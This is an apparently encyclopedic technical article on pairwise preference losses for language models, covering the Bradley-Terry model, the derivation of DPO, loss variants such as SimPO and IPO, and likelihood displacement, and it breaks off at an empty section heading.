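# Pairwise preference losses for training language models beyond preference tuning

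## From paired comparisons to a loss for language models

A pairwise preference loss is a formula for training a model to score one item above another. A loss measures how badly a model does on its training data, and training adjusts the model's parameters to lower it. For language models, the items are texts, usually two responses to the same prompt. The best-known version, direct preference optimization (DPO), dates from 2023, and developers mostly use it to fit chatbots to the judgments of people who read two responses and pick the better one. The underlying formula is much older and comes from the statistics of taste tests and chess tournaments. It does not depend on who or what makes the choice, so researchers have also used it to make models forget material, to train small edits to a model's internal activations, and to train on pairs ranked by a program.

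### The Bradley-Terry model

The statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published their model of paired comparisons in 1952. Bradley came to the subject through food tasting. He explained in *Paired Comparisons* (1982) that people who judge taste or smell tire quickly and find a few samples easier to evaluate than many. The mathematician Ernst Zermelo had already worked out the same model for chess in the late 1920s. *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (Hamilton, Tawn and Firth, 2023) lists later uses, from journal citations and wine tasting to language models.

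The model gives every item i a positive number wᵢ, its worth. The probability that i beats j is i's share of the two worths:

P(i beats j) = wᵢ / (wᵢ + wⱼ)

Let the score sᵢ be the natural logarithm of the worth. Dividing top and bottom by wᵢ then gives

P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(sᵢ − sⱼ))) = σ(sᵢ − sⱼ)

where σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. Equal scores give a probability of one half. A lead of 1 gives 0.73 and a lead of 2 gives 0.88.

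Bradley analyzed a taste test of four variants of one product and obtained fitted worths of 0.11, 0.52, 0.23 and 0.14. Variant 2's score is therefore about 1.57 higher than variant 1's, which predicts that it should win 83% of their comparisons. Tasters 
preferred it in 112 of 140, or 80%. No one compared variants 3 and 4 directly, but the fitted worths still predict that variant 3 should win about 62% of the time.

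Predictions of this kind assume that odds multiply. If i beats j at odds of 2 to 1, and j beats k at 3 to 1, then i must beat k at 6 to 1. Hamilton and colleagues show, following a 1955 argument by the statistician I. J. Good, that this rule leads to the Bradley-Terry model, because logarithms turn the product of odds into a sum of score differences. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026) states the condition in terms of cycles: a single score per item exists only if the log-odds around every cycle of comparisons add up to zero. No set of scores can therefore describe a judge who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A.

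Bradley found that the model usually fitted data from food research. When it did not, one of the samples often had some characteristic that the others lacked. Disagreement between judges can also cause problems. In a small example from 1952, two tasters compared roast pork from hogs on three diets. One taster picked the first diet's roast in 1 comparison out of 10, and the other picked it in 7 out of 10. The pooled data make the three diets look nearly equal, which is true of neither taster, so a score describes only the particular source of rankings it was fitted to.

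### What a score means

Adding the same constant c to every score leaves the differences between scores unchanged, since (sᵢ + c) − (sⱼ + c) = sᵢ − sⱼ. Comparison data therefore cannot determine the absolute level of the scores, so statisticians fix it by convention. Bradley made the worths add up to one, while *Alternative Strategies for Active Learning with Bayesian Bradley Terry Model* (2026) makes the scores add up to zero. When the items are responses to prompts, and both members of a pair always answer the same prompt, the constant can differ from one prompt to the next, and the derivation of DPO depends on this freedom.

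The size of the scores also needs a convention. Suppose that a judge perceives the quality qᵢ of each item with some random error, and picks whichever item seems better at that moment. If the difference between the two errors follows a logistic distribution with scale τ, then

P(i beats j) = σ((qᵢ − qⱼ) / τ)

Doubling every quality and τ leaves all the probabilities unchanged, so a lead of 2 has no definite meaning until the scale of the noise is fixed. The Bradley-Terry model sets this scale to 1, as *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) states. Elo chess ratings use a different unit, with a lead of 400 points meaning odds of ten to one, or a lead of about 2.3 on the Bradley-Terry scale.

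The logistic shape is also partly a convention. The psychologist L. L. Thurstone proposed a model with normally distributed errors in 1927, and Bradley reported that the two models give very similar results in practice.

### From the model to a loss

Suppose now that the scores are unknown and the comparisons are on record. Call the winner of each pair the chosen response and the loser the rejected response. The Bradley-Terry model gives each recorded outcome the probability σ(s_chosen − s_rejected). If the comparisons are independent, the probability of the whole record is the product of these terms, and the standard way to fit the model is to look for the scores that make the product as large as possible. Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum, and flipping the sign turns a quantity to maximize into one to minimize:

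loss = − Σ log σ(s_chosen − s_rejected)

This negative log-likelihood is the pairwise logistic loss. The difference inside the brackets is the margin, written Δ. Most uses in language models multiply the margin by a positive scale parameter β, so the loss for a single pair is −log σ(βΔ). The loss is log 2, or about 0.69, when the margin is zero, and falls towards zero as the margin grows.

Finite best scores exist only if the data contain some upsets. Bradley considered what would happen if the tasters had always preferred variants 2 and 3 to variants 1 and 4. The fitted worths of variants 1 and 4 would drop to zero, so their scores would go to minus infinity. Bradley thought such cases unusual in applications, but they are normal in language-model training, where a dataset typically contains each pair once, with one label. A flexible enough model can then keep lowering the loss by widening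 the margin without limit.

The loss was first used in language-model training to fit reward models. A reward model is a language model with an extra layer that outputs a single number for a prompt and a response. Developers fit it to human choices with the pairwise logistic loss, then use reinforcement learning to train a second language model to write responses that the reward model scores highly. This two-stage procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). DPO combines the two stages into one, so it needs a score that comes from the language model being trained.

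### Log-probabilities, reference models and KL divergence

A language model writes a response one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each position, it gives every possible next token a probability that depends on the prompt x and the tokens so far. The probability of a whole response y, written π(y|x), is the product of its tokens' probabilities. For example, a response with three tokens of probabilities 0.5, 0.2 and 0.9 has probability 0.09. In practice, people use the logarithm of this probability, which is the sum of the tokens' log-probabilities and here equals about −2.4. Adding a token can't raise this sum, so long responses tend to have very low log-probabilities, however good they are.

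The raw log-probability therefore mixes quality with length and word rarity. A common remedy is to measure how much the log-probability has changed from that of a reference model, π_ref, which is a frozen copy of the language model, usually from just before training. This change is the log-ratio of the response, log π(y|x) − log π_ref(y|x). A log-ratio of 0.7 means training has made the response about twice as probable. If training has not changed a response's probability, its log-ratio is zero, whatever its length.

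The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence extends this from one response to the whole model. It is the average log-ratio over the responses that the trained model itself writes:

KL(π ‖ π_ref) = Σ_y π(y|x) · log [π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)]

The sum runs over all possible responses. It equals zero if the two models assign identical probabilities and is positive otherwise. Swapping the two models generally gives a different value, so the KL divergence is not a distance in the ordinary sense.

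### The derivation of DPO

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, started from the objective that RLHF already used. Given a reward r(x, y), find the language model π that maximizes

average reward − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

with the average taken over the responses that π writes. The KL term keeps the trained model close to the texts on which the reward model is accurate, and it stops the trained model from collapsing onto a few high-reward answers. The number β sets the price of moving away from the reference model.

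This problem has an exact solution. The KL divergence is an average log-ratio, so the whole objective is the average of r(x, y) − β log [π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)]. Dividing by −β turns it into a quantity to minimize, the average of log [π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)] − r(x, y)/β. The reward can move inside the logarithm, which leaves

log [ π(y|x) / (π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β)) ]

The denominator looks almost like a probability distribution over responses, except that it does not add up to one. Let Z(x) be its sum over all possible responses. Dividing by Z(x) gives a proper distribution:

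π_opt(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

For each prompt, we now minimize KL(π ‖ π_opt) − log Z(x). The second term does not depend on π, and the first is smallest, at zero, when π equals π_opt. The best model is therefore the reference model with every response reweighted by the exponential of its reward. This formula is of little direct use for finding π_opt, because Z(x) is a sum over every text the model could write.

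Rafailov and colleagues turned it around. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

r(x, y) = β log [π_opt(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)] + β log Z(x)

The reward is β times a log-ratio, plus a term that depends on the prompt alone. Now put this reward into the Bradley-Terry model as the score. Both responses in a pair answer the same prompt, so both scores contain the same β log Z(x), and the subtraction removes it. What remains is

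P(chosen beats rejected) = σ(β · [log-ratio of chosen − log-ratio of rejected])

The last step replaces the unknown π_opt with the model in training and minimizes the negative log-likelihood of the recorded choices. The DPO loss for one pair is −log σ(βΔ), where Δ is the difference between the two log-ratios. Computing it takes four log-probabilities, two from the trained model and two from the reference model. Training requires neither a separate reward model nor text generation. The loss has no explicit KL term, and *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) notes that the KL constraint enters only through the reference model.

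The change of variables loses no generality. Rafailov and colleagues proved that every reward function, up to a constant for each prompt, equals β times the log-ratio of some model, if the reference model gives every response a nonzero probability. They also tested the method on language models of up to 6 billion parameters. On summaries of Reddit posts, GPT-4, acting as judge, chose the DPO model's summary over a human-written one about 61% of the time, compared with 57% for the usual reinforcement learning algorithm at its best setting.

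It helps to see how large a change the optimum can demand. Kim, Bae and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Optimization by Estimating the Ratio of the Data Distribution*, write the condition at the optimum as

π_opt(chosen) / π_opt(rejected) = π_ref(chosen) / π_ref(rejected) × (odds that judges prefer the chosen response)^(1/β)

Rafailov and colleagues used β = 0.1 by default, which gives an exponent of 1/β = 10. If judges prefer one response at odds of 4 to 1, the original ratio of the two responses' probabilities is multiplied by 4^10, or about a million. For a single pair, the condition fixes only the ratio of the two probabilities, not whether the chosen response becomes more probable or the rejected one less. Kruzhilov (2026) points out in *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO* that β is strictly the coefficient on the KL penalty divided by the scale of the annotators'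 noise, which is set to 1 by convention.

### Four choices

DPO is one member of a family. Gaikwad (2025), in *When Are Two RLHF Objectives the Same?*, writes the general form as a loss on the difference between the scores of two responses. Anyone who uses the pairwise logistic loss on a language model has to settle four things:

- what gives the score
- which text is the chosen response
- which text is the rejected response
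- which parameters training may change.

A reward model's score is the output of its extra layer, and DPO's score is the log-ratio. SimPO, a variant, drops the reference model and uses the average log-probability per token, which accounts for length directly. ORPO, another variant, compares the odds of the two responses instead of their probabilities. Gaikwad compared 33 methods and found that ten of them, including DPO, reduce to the same form.

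The developer can also choose which parameters to train. In Bradley's taste tests, the parameters were the scores themselves, one number per sample. DPO usually trains the language model's weights. The same loss can instead leave every weight fixed and train a steering vector, a list of numbers that the developer adds to the model's internal activations while it runs. This works because the log-probabilities, and therefore the margin, depend on the vector.

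The texts to compare still have to be chosen. For example, suppose the question is "Where was the novelist Lena Hartmann born?", and Hartmann is an invented person. Answer A is "She was born in Ulm." Answer B is "I don't know where she was born." The ranking of these answers could come from at least four sources.

| Source of the ranking | Chosen | Rejected | Ground for the ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
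| A human reader | A | B | A is more helpful |
| An automatic checker | A | B | A matches a stored record |
| A deletion request | B | A | Hartmann wants the model to stop giving out personal details |
| The origin of the text | A | B | A person wrote A, and the model generated B |

Suppose the reference model gives A a log-probability of −4.0 and B a log-probability of −3.0, and after some training these become −3.5 and −5.0. A's log-ratio is then 0.5 and B's is −2.0. If A is the chosen response, the margin is 2.5, and at β = 0.1 the loss is −log σ(0.25), or about 0.58, down from 0.69 before training. Under the deletion request the roles are reversed, so the margin is −2.5 and the same model has a loss of about 0.83. The computation is otherwise identical, and no term in it depends on why one response is ranked above the other.

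One of the first DPO experiments used no human judges. Rafailov and colleagues took 25,000 film review openings, sampled four continuations of each, and used a sentiment classifier to pick the more positive continuation in each of the six possible pairs.

Search and recommendation systems had used pairwise losses much earlier. *Learning to Rank using Gradient Descent* (Burges, Shaked and colleagues, 2005) introduced RankNet, a neural network trained to order web search results with the same logistic function of a score difference, on pairs derived from relevance ratings. *BPR* (Rendle, Freudenthaler and colleagues, 2012) introduced Bayesian personalized ranking, which used no explicit judgments and instead treated any item a user had bought or clicked on as preferred to any item the user had not.

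The Bradley-Terry model describes noisy choices, and σ(βΔ) is supposed to be the probability that a judge picks the chosen response. A checker that instead compares an answer with a stored record returns the same verdict every time. Burges and colleagues observed that no set of underlying worths can reproduce even a simple ranking in which A is certain to beat B and C, and B is certain to beat C. Such rankings have no true odds for the loss to recover and no noise to set the scale. The loss still works as a smooth penalty for scoring two texts in the wrong order. Rendle and colleagues derived their version from a probability model of users' preferences, then noted that it resembles a count of correctly ordered pairs, with the smooth log σ in place of an all-or-nothing step. But with a deterministic checker, β and the margin at which training should stop have to be chosen on some basis other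 than the statistics of human choice.

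## The shape of the loss and what it does to the two probabilities

### How the push fades

Training lowers a loss in small steps, and the gradient gives the direction and size of each step. For a single pair, the pairwise logistic loss −log σ(βΔ) equals log(1 + exp(−βΔ)). Its derivative with respect to the margin is

d loss / dΔ = −β · exp(−βΔ) / (1 + exp(−βΔ)) = −β · σ(−βΔ)

The factor σ(−βΔ) is the logistic weight. It equals the probability, under the Bradley-Terry model, that the rejected response beats the chosen one.

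In DPO, the reference model's share of the margin is a constant, so the gradient with respect to the model's parameters is

−β · σ(−βΔ) · [∇ log π(chosen) − ∇ log π(rejected)]

as *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) also writes it. The bracket pushes the chosen response up and the rejected response down with equal weight. The reference model affects only the factor in front.

The table shows how that factor changes at β = 0.1. Margins are in nats (natural-log units), so a margin of 10 means that training has multiplied the ratio of the two probabilities by e^10, or about 22,000.

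| Margin Δ (nats) | βΔ | Loss | Logistic weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| −10 | −1 | 1.313 | 0.73 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.693 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 1 | 0.313 | 0.27 |
| 30 | 3 | 0.049 | 0.05 |

A pair with a margin of 30 nats has about a tenth of its initial weight, so later training concentrates on pairs that are still close or in the wrong order.

The weight never reaches zero, though. Suppose a judge picks the chosen response with probability p. The average loss is lowest where σ(βΔ) = p, which gives a best margin of

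Δ = log[p / (1 − p)] / β

At β = 0.1, the best margin is 13.9 nats for p = 0.8 and 46 nats for p = 0.99. It grows without limit as p approaches 1, so a pair that always has the same label has no finite best margin. During training, the margin on such a pair keeps growing, but more slowly as the weight fades. Once βΔ is large, the weight is close to exp(−βΔ), and if nothing else about the steps changes, the margin grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps. Doubling the length of training then adds about 7 nats at β = 0.1. The final margin depends on when the developer stops training, and no property of the pair determines it.

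### Hinge, squared and offset losses

Other curves can replace the logistic one. *Generalized Preference Optimization* (Tang, Guo and colleagues, 2024) treats each pair as a classification problem where the model predicts which response wins. The natural measure of error is the number of pairs the model puts in the wrong order. That count is flat almost everywhere, so it has no useful gradient, and developers replace it with a smooth or piecewise-linear curve that slopes downwards at zero. DPO uses the logistic curve, SLiC (sequence likelihood calibration) uses the hinge loss, familiar from support vector machines, and IPO (identity preference optimization) uses a squared loss.

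The next table shows the push on u, where u is the scaled margin βΔ and the push is the negative of the loss's slope with respect to u. A positive push widens the margin and a negative one narrows it.

| Loss | Formula | Push at u = 0 | Push at u = 1 | Push at u = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic (DPO) | log(1 + exp(−u)) | 0.50 | 0.27 | 0.05 |
| Logistic with an offset of 1 | log(1 + exp(1 − u)) | 0.73 | 0.50 | 0.12 |
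| Hinge (SLiC) | max(0, 1 − u) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Squared (IPO) | (u − 1)² | 2 | 0 | −4 |

The hinge loss pushes the margin up at full strength until it reaches its target, then stops. The squared loss is lowest at a specific margin, 10 nats at β = 0.1, and pushes the margin back down if it goes further. With either loss, a pair that always has the same label no longer pushes its margin up without limit. Tang and colleagues note that the paper introducing IPO had already described this unlimited growth as a failure of DPO. A drawback of the squared loss is that it penalizes a pair for being too well separated even when the separation is a side effect of learning from other pairs.

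Near u = 0, the curves are hard to tell apart. Tang and colleagues expand a general loss f around zero and keep two terms:

f(βΔ) ≈ f(0) + f′(0) · βΔ + ½ f″(0) · β²Δ²

The first-order term rewards a larger margin. The second-order term penalizes large margins of either sign, which keeps the model near the reference model on the pairs in the dataset. The relative strength of this penalty is |f″(0)/f′(0)|, which is 1 for the squared loss and ½ for the logistic loss. By this measure, a logistic loss behaves at first like a squared loss with half the β. The hinge loss is linear near zero, so it has no such penalty until the margin reaches the corner. Tang and colleagues found, in a controlled experiment and in a summarization task, that the variants performed similarly once each had a suitable β.

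An offset γ changes the logistic loss to −log σ(βΔ − γ). This shifts the curve right by γ/β nats, so the gradient stays large up to a larger margin, but still no finite margin minimizes the loss. *Direct Preference Optimization with an Offset* (Amini, Vieira and Cotterell, 2024) makes the offset depend on the pair, because a harmful answer should lose to a harmless one by more than a slightly clumsy answer loses to a polished one. If the judge's errors are logistic, as in the Bradley-Terry model, σ(βΔ − γ) is the probability that the chosen response wins by more than γ.

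Amini and colleagues set γ to an increasing function of the difference between the two responses' quality ratings. They tested it by training GPT-2 Large to write positive film reviews, with a sentiment classifier supplying the ratings. For each run they recorded the average sentiment and the KL divergence from the starting model, then looked for the runs that no other run beat on both measures. With 5,000 pairs, all of these runs used the offset. The share was 66% with 7,500 pairs and 100% with 10,000. When they trained models to avoid toxic text, the shares were 100%, 100% and 57% as the number of pairs rose from 8,000 to 10,000. This version requires a rating for each response, so a ranking alone is not enough.

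### SimPO and the length of responses

SimPO changes both the score and the shape of the loss. Meng, Xia and Chen (2024), in *SimPO*, argued that the quantity DPO trains doesn't match the one that guides generation. Training raises the chosen response's log-ratio between the trained model and the reference model, but generation uses only the trained model and depends roughly on the average log-probability per token. In almost half of the training pairs that a DPO model ranked correctly by log-ratio, the chosen response had a lower average log-probability than the rejected one.

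SimPO therefore uses the average itself as the score, with a fixed offset γ:

loss = −log σ( β · [log π(chosen) / length of chosen − log π(rejected) / length of rejected] − γ )

Suppose the chosen response has 100 tokens with an average log-probability of −1.0, and the rejected response has 50 tokens with an average of −1.2. The chosen response's total log-probability is 40 nats lower (−100 versus −60), but its average is 0.2 higher. With β = 2 and γ = 0.5, the number inside σ is 2 × 0.2 − 0.5 = −0.1, and the loss is about 0.74. SimPO needs a larger β because averages differ much less than totals. Meng and colleagues recommend values of 2.0 to 2.5, with γ between 0.5 and 1.5.

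They removed the two changes one at a time and measured the result on AlpacaEval 2, where GPT-4 Turbo compares a model's answers to 805 prompts with its own. The figures are win rates corrected for length.

| Version | Mistral-7B, base model | Mistral-7B, instruction-tuned |
|---|---|---|
| SimPO | 21.5% | 32.1% |
| SimPO without length normalization | 11.9% | 19.1% |
| SimPO without the offset | 16.8% | 30.9% |
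| DPO | 15.1% | 26.8% |

Without division by length, SimPO did worse than DPO. The model wrote long and repetitive text, and the learned margin was negative for pairs whose chosen response was shorter. Meng and colleagues also measured the rank correlation between a response's average log-probability and its length on held-out data. It was 0.82 without length normalization, 0.59 for DPO and 0.34 for SimPO.

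DPO falls in the middle because the reference model removes only part of the length effect. A log-ratio is still a sum over tokens. If training raises every token's log-probability by 0.05 nats, a response of 200 tokens gains 10 nats and a response of 20 tokens gains 1. When the chosen responses in a dataset tend to be longer, training can easily widen the margin through a small change spread over many tokens. R-DPO, another variant in the same comparison, counters this by adding a term to the margin that grows with the chosen response's extra length, which reduces the gradient from that pair. R-DPO scored 17.4% to DPO's 15.1% on the Mistral base model, and 17.6% to DPO's 18.2% on a Llama 3 base model.

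As SimPO's offset γ rose, the model ranked more held-out pairs correctly, but its win rate rose and then fell. Larger values also lowered the average log-probability of the chosen responses. SimPO has no reference model, so nothing in the loss keeps the model near its starting point. Meng and colleagues found that the KL divergence stayed reasonably small anyway, which they credited to low learning rates and varied data. They warned that the model could in principle reach a low loss while its text degenerated. SimPO's score is also the basis of a loss for unlearning.

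Researchers still disagree about whether any variant reliably beats DPO. Meng and colleagues tuned every method they compared, and SimPO beat DPO on AlpacaEval 2 in all four settings, while IPO and SLiC still did worse than DPO in all four. *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (2026) cites Li's 2026 comparison of 20 DPO variants, in which none beat the original after a correction for the number of comparisons. The SimPO ablation is better evidence for dividing by length when the score has no reference model than for any particular loss shape.

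### One difference, two probabilities

All the losses so far depend on the two responses only through a difference. For example, two models might start from the same reference model. In the first, training raises the log-probability of the chosen response by 5 nats and lowers that of the rejected response by 5. In the second, training lowers the log-probability of the chosen response by 5 nats and that of the rejected response by 15. The difference between the two log-probabilities shifts by 10 nats in favor of the chosen response in both models.

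| Change in chosen | Change in rejected | Margin | Loss at β = 0.1 | Chosen response is now |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +5 | −5 | 10 | 0.313 | 148 times more probable |
| −5 | −15 | 10 | 0.313 | 148 times less probable |

The loss and the logistic weight are identical for the two models, so the training signal doesn't favour the first. In the earlier example, the invented novelist Lena Hartmann wants a model to stop giving out her birthplace. The chosen response is "I don't know where she was born" and the rejected one names Ulm. The second model rarely says Ulm, but it also says "I don't know" less often than before. The lost probability has gone to some other answer, which might be a different town.

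The second pattern is common. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) named it likelihood displacement in *Unintentional Unalignment*. They defined it as occurring when training lowers both the loss and the average log-probability of the chosen responses in a dataset. They call it benign if the responses that gain probability are as good as the chosen one, and catastrophic if those responses are much worse.

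Researchers had attributed the drop in the chosen response's probability to limited model capacity, interference between many examples or tokens, or the fine-tuning that usually comes before DPO. Razin and colleagues designed an experiment in which the first two were unlikely causes. Each prompt contained a statement, and the model had to answer with a single token whether it agreed. After ordinary fine-tuning on the chosen tokens, they ran DPO on one prompt with one pair of tokens, and repeated this for ten prompts. The table gives the average probability of the chosen token at the start and at its lowest point.

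| Model | Chosen over rejected | Probability of chosen | Notable tokens that gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | Yes over No | 0.96 → 0.27 | other spellings of "yes" |
| OLMo-1B | No over Never | 0.85 → 0.01 | "No" after a space, but also "Yes" |
| Gemma-2B | Yes over No | 0.99 → 0.77 | other spellings of "yes" |
| Gemma-2B | No over Never | 0.65 → 0.44 | "no", but also "yes" and "Yeah" |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes over No | 0.99 → 0.03 | other spellings of "yes" |
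| Llama-3-8B | Sure over Yes | 0.98 → 0.39 | "sure", but also "Maybe", "No" and "Never" |

The size of the fall in the chosen response's probability is a poor predictor of harm. Llama's probability of "Yes" fell almost to zero, but it shifted to the same word with different capitalization or a leading space. The reversals of meaning occurred when the chosen and rejected tokens were near-synonyms. Razin and colleagues found similar results when they skipped the initial fine-tuning and when they used IPO, so neither that stage nor the logistic curve can be the whole cause.

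### Overlapping gradients

A short calculation shows how the chosen response can fall while the loss pushes it up. Write g₊ for the gradient of the chosen response's log-probability and g₋ for that of the rejected one. DPO moves the parameters in the direction g₊ − g₋. To first order, and leaving out a common factor, the effects are

- change in log π(chosen) = ‖g₊‖² − g₊·g₋
- change in log π(rejected) = g₊·g₋ − ‖g₋‖²

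The inner product g₊·g₋ measures how much the two gradients align. If it exceeds ‖g₊‖², the chosen response loses probability. For example, suppose ‖g₊‖² = 1, ‖g₋‖² = 4 and g₊·g₋ = 1.5. The log-probability of the chosen response changes by −0.5 and that of the rejected one by −2.5, so the margin grows by 2 while both fall. Some researchers call this coupling gradient entanglement. Similar texts tend to have similar gradients, so a parameter change that makes one less likely usually affects the other too.

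The geometry of single tokens also explains why "Yes" can gain from a preference for "No" over "Never". At each position, a language model computes a vector called a hidden embedding. Every token in the vocabulary also has its own vector, called an unembedding, and the token's logit is the inner product of the two. The softmax function turns logits into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing each result by the sum of the results. If the unembeddings stay fixed, a DPO step moves the hidden embedding in the direction of the chosen token's unembedding minus the rejected token's.

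In a toy case with two dimensions, one for negation and one for everyday speech, let "No" be (1, 1), "Never" (2, 0) and "Yes" (−1, 1). Subtracting "Never" from "No" removes what the two similar vectors share and leaves (−1, 1), which happens to be the vector for the opposite answer, "Yes". A unit step in this direction raises the logit of "Yes" by 2, leaves that of "No" unchanged and lowers that of "Never" by 2. If the starting probabilities are 0.6 for "No", 0.3 for "Yes" and 0.1 for "Never", the average logit change is 0.4. Subtracting this average gives the initial rates of change in log-probability: −0.4 for "No", +1.6 for "Yes" and −2.4 for "Never".

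For responses of many tokens, Razin and colleagues derived a measure they call the centered hidden embedding similarity, or CHES. Let H₊ be the sum of the hidden embeddings over the chosen response, and H₋ the same sum over the rejected one. Then

CHES = H₊·H₋ − ‖H₊‖²

This has the same form as the condition for the chosen response's probability to fall, with embeddings in place of gradients. To test it, they ranked the pairs in a standard preference dataset, UltraFeedback, by CHES and trained models on subsets of 512 pairs from five points in the ranking. In all three models, the probability of the chosen responses fell more on subsets with higher scores, and it rose on the lowest-scoring subsets. Two simpler measures, the number of edits between the texts and the similarity of their final embeddings, did not predict the falls. CHES measures similarity in the model's embeddings, which can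 differ from how similar the texts seem to a reader. Pairs with high scores often had a longer rejected response, because almost all inner products between embeddings are positive and a longer text contributes more of them.

Near-identical pairs raise a second problem, which Mao, Xu and colleagues (2025) illustrate with arithmetic in *As Simple as Fine-tuning*. Two solutions are identical except that one writes 3 + 5 = 8 and the other 3 + 5 = 7. The model gives the correct digit a probability of 0.8 and the wrong one 0.05. If the reference model gave the two digits equal probabilities, the margin is log(0.8/0.05), or about 2.8 nats. At β = 0.1 the logistic weight is still 0.43, close to its starting value, although the model already strongly prefers the right answer. The loss keeps lowering the wrong digit's probability, and the entire margin has to come from a single token. *A Zeroth-Order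 Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) lists several studies in which DPO made models worse at mathematics and reasoning, and adds that displacement is especially harmful there because only a few responses are correct.

### Where the probability goes

Ren and Sutherland (2024) showed in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning* that pushing down an unlikely token in the rejected response shifts probability mostly to whichever token was already the most likely. They called this the squeezing effect. It follows from the softmax function. A gradient step that lowers the log-probability of a rejected token reduces that token's logit and raises every other token's logit in proportion to its current probability, so tokens that are already likely get the largest increases.

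Suppose four tokens have probabilities of 0.70, 0.20, 0.09 and 0.01, and training pushes down the last one with a step of size 1.

| Token | Before | Change in logit | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most likely | 0.70 | +0.70 | 0.80 |
| Second | 0.20 | +0.20 | 0.14 |
| Third | 0.09 | +0.09 | 0.06 |
| Rejected | 0.01 | −0.99 | 0.002 |

The rejected token's probability was already close to zero, so most of the leading token's 0.10 gain in probability came from tokens that were neither preferred nor rejected in training. If the second most likely token belongs to a good answer, that answer has become less likely.

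DPO also pushes up the chosen response. Where the two responses share all their preceding text, the gradient terms proportional to each token's current probability cancel, so the loss directly pushes only the logits of the chosen and rejected tokens. After the first difference, the responses have different preceding text and the terms no longer cancel. Pushing down the rejected response can then squeeze the probabilities at its own positions, which also affects the probabilities in similar contexts.

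Ren and Sutherland tested this on models with 410 million to 2.8 billion parameters. They trained on 5,000 pairs and, for 500 of the prompts, tracked the log-probabilities of many texts, including rephrasings of both responses. During DPO, every kind of response they tracked became less likely. Rephrasings of the chosen response fell more slowly than rephrasings of the rejected one, so the models were still learning to distinguish the two. To find where the probability had gone, they recorded the most likely next token at each position in the chosen response. The total log-probability of these tokens rose from −113 to −63 in eight epochs (passes through the data). Ren and Sutherland suggest that this concentration of probability on the most likely tokens explains why models trained with DPO for too long repeat phrases. *Gradient-Gated DPO* reports that, in the smallest of these models, both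 responses became less likely and probability concentrated in the same way.

*Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025), which studies models that take both images and text, found that the fading logistic weight often fails to protect rejected responses to which the model already assigns low probability. The loss on easy pairs is small, but the gradient from the rejected response can stay disproportionately large.

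Another explanation starts from the objective behind DPO. Pipano, Sabach and colleagues (2026) showed in *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* that two different objectives lead to the same DPO loss. The usual one has a KL penalty over every possible response, while the other penalizes only the responses in the dataset. Let t be a response's new probability divided by its probability under the reference model. In the second objective, the penalty on a response in the dataset is proportional to t log t, which is lowest at t = 1/e, or about 0.37, and moving probability to texts outside the dataset carries no penalty. If at least one of those texts has a reward as high as any in the dataset, every optimal model reduces each response in the dataset, chosen or rejected, to at most 37% of its original probability. That condition is easy to meet because the dataset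 has only two responses per prompt and there are countless alternatives.

DPO doesn't always lower the probability of chosen responses, though *Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems* (2026) reviews the stronger claim that it inevitably does. The claim relies on the average log-ratio over texts written by the reference model, which equals −KL(π_ref ‖ π) and so can't be positive. But that average covers everything the reference model writes, and chosen responses are a selected part of it, so their probability can rise while the probability of the rest falls. In the experiments by Razin and colleagues, it did rise when the pairs had low CHES scores.

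### When displacement does harm

DPO has improved many chatbots despite displacement, which Razin and colleagues take as a sign that displacement is often benign in general chat. In their next experiment, it was harmful. For each unsafe prompt, they sampled two responses from each of two chat models that already refused most unsafe requests. They ranked refusals above compliance and used a reward model to break ties. In over 70% of the pairs, both responses were refusals.

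After DPO, Gemma-2B-IT's refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 80.5% to 54.8%, and Llama-3-8B-Instruct's fell from 74.4% to 33.4%. The rates fell by similar amounts on held-out prompts. Training the models to prefer one refusal to another lowered the probability of refusals in general, and compliance was the main alternative. This happened even though the refusal was ranked higher in every pair with a refusal and a compliant answer, and the training data was not designed to reward helpfulness.

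The result also shows that sampling responses from the model itself does not always prevent the damage. The squeezing effect suggests that it should help, because it avoids rejected responses with a low probability under the model. Razin and colleagues sampled their responses this way, and the model still refused far less often after training. Samples from a model that nearly always refuses are likely to resemble each other, so the pairs were too similar.

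### A likelihood term on the chosen response

The most direct remedy is to add −λ log π(chosen) to the loss, with λ setting the term's strength. This is the ordinary supervised fine-tuning loss, which depends only on the chosen response. In the earlier example, the model that lowered the chosen response's log-probability by 5 nats would then have a higher total loss than the one that raised it.

In the refusal experiment, the added term prevented refusal rates from falling. *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* also found little decline in the probability of the chosen responses when it combined a likelihood term with length-normalized DPO. However, it did not run the same training without the term, so it cannot show how much the term contributed.

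Fitting the chosen text more closely may make a model worse at chat. Mao and colleagues point out that methods with a likelihood term avoid collapse on mathematical data but do poorly on chat benchmarks. In the SimPO comparison, CPO, which has such a term, scored 9.8% on the Mistral base model, while DPO scored 15.1%. CPO also drops the reference model, so the likelihood term may not explain the whole gap.

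In *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter—If You Train Them Right*, Pang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) apply the two losses to different pairs. They divided UltraFeedback into three bands by the gap between the two responses' ratings and trained a Llama 3 model with DPO on 5,000 pairs from each band. Performance got worse as the gap narrowed. Their method, MixDPO, uses DPO on pairs with a wide gap, then ordinary fine-tuning on the chosen responses from the remaining pairs. With a threshold of half a rating point, 7,387 of about 61,000 pairs went to fine-tuning. MixDPO beat DPO on three chat benchmarks, and fine-tuning on the close pairs worked better than discarding them. However, a small gap in ratings is not the same as a high CHES score, because two very different answers can be equally good.

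### Filtering similar pairs

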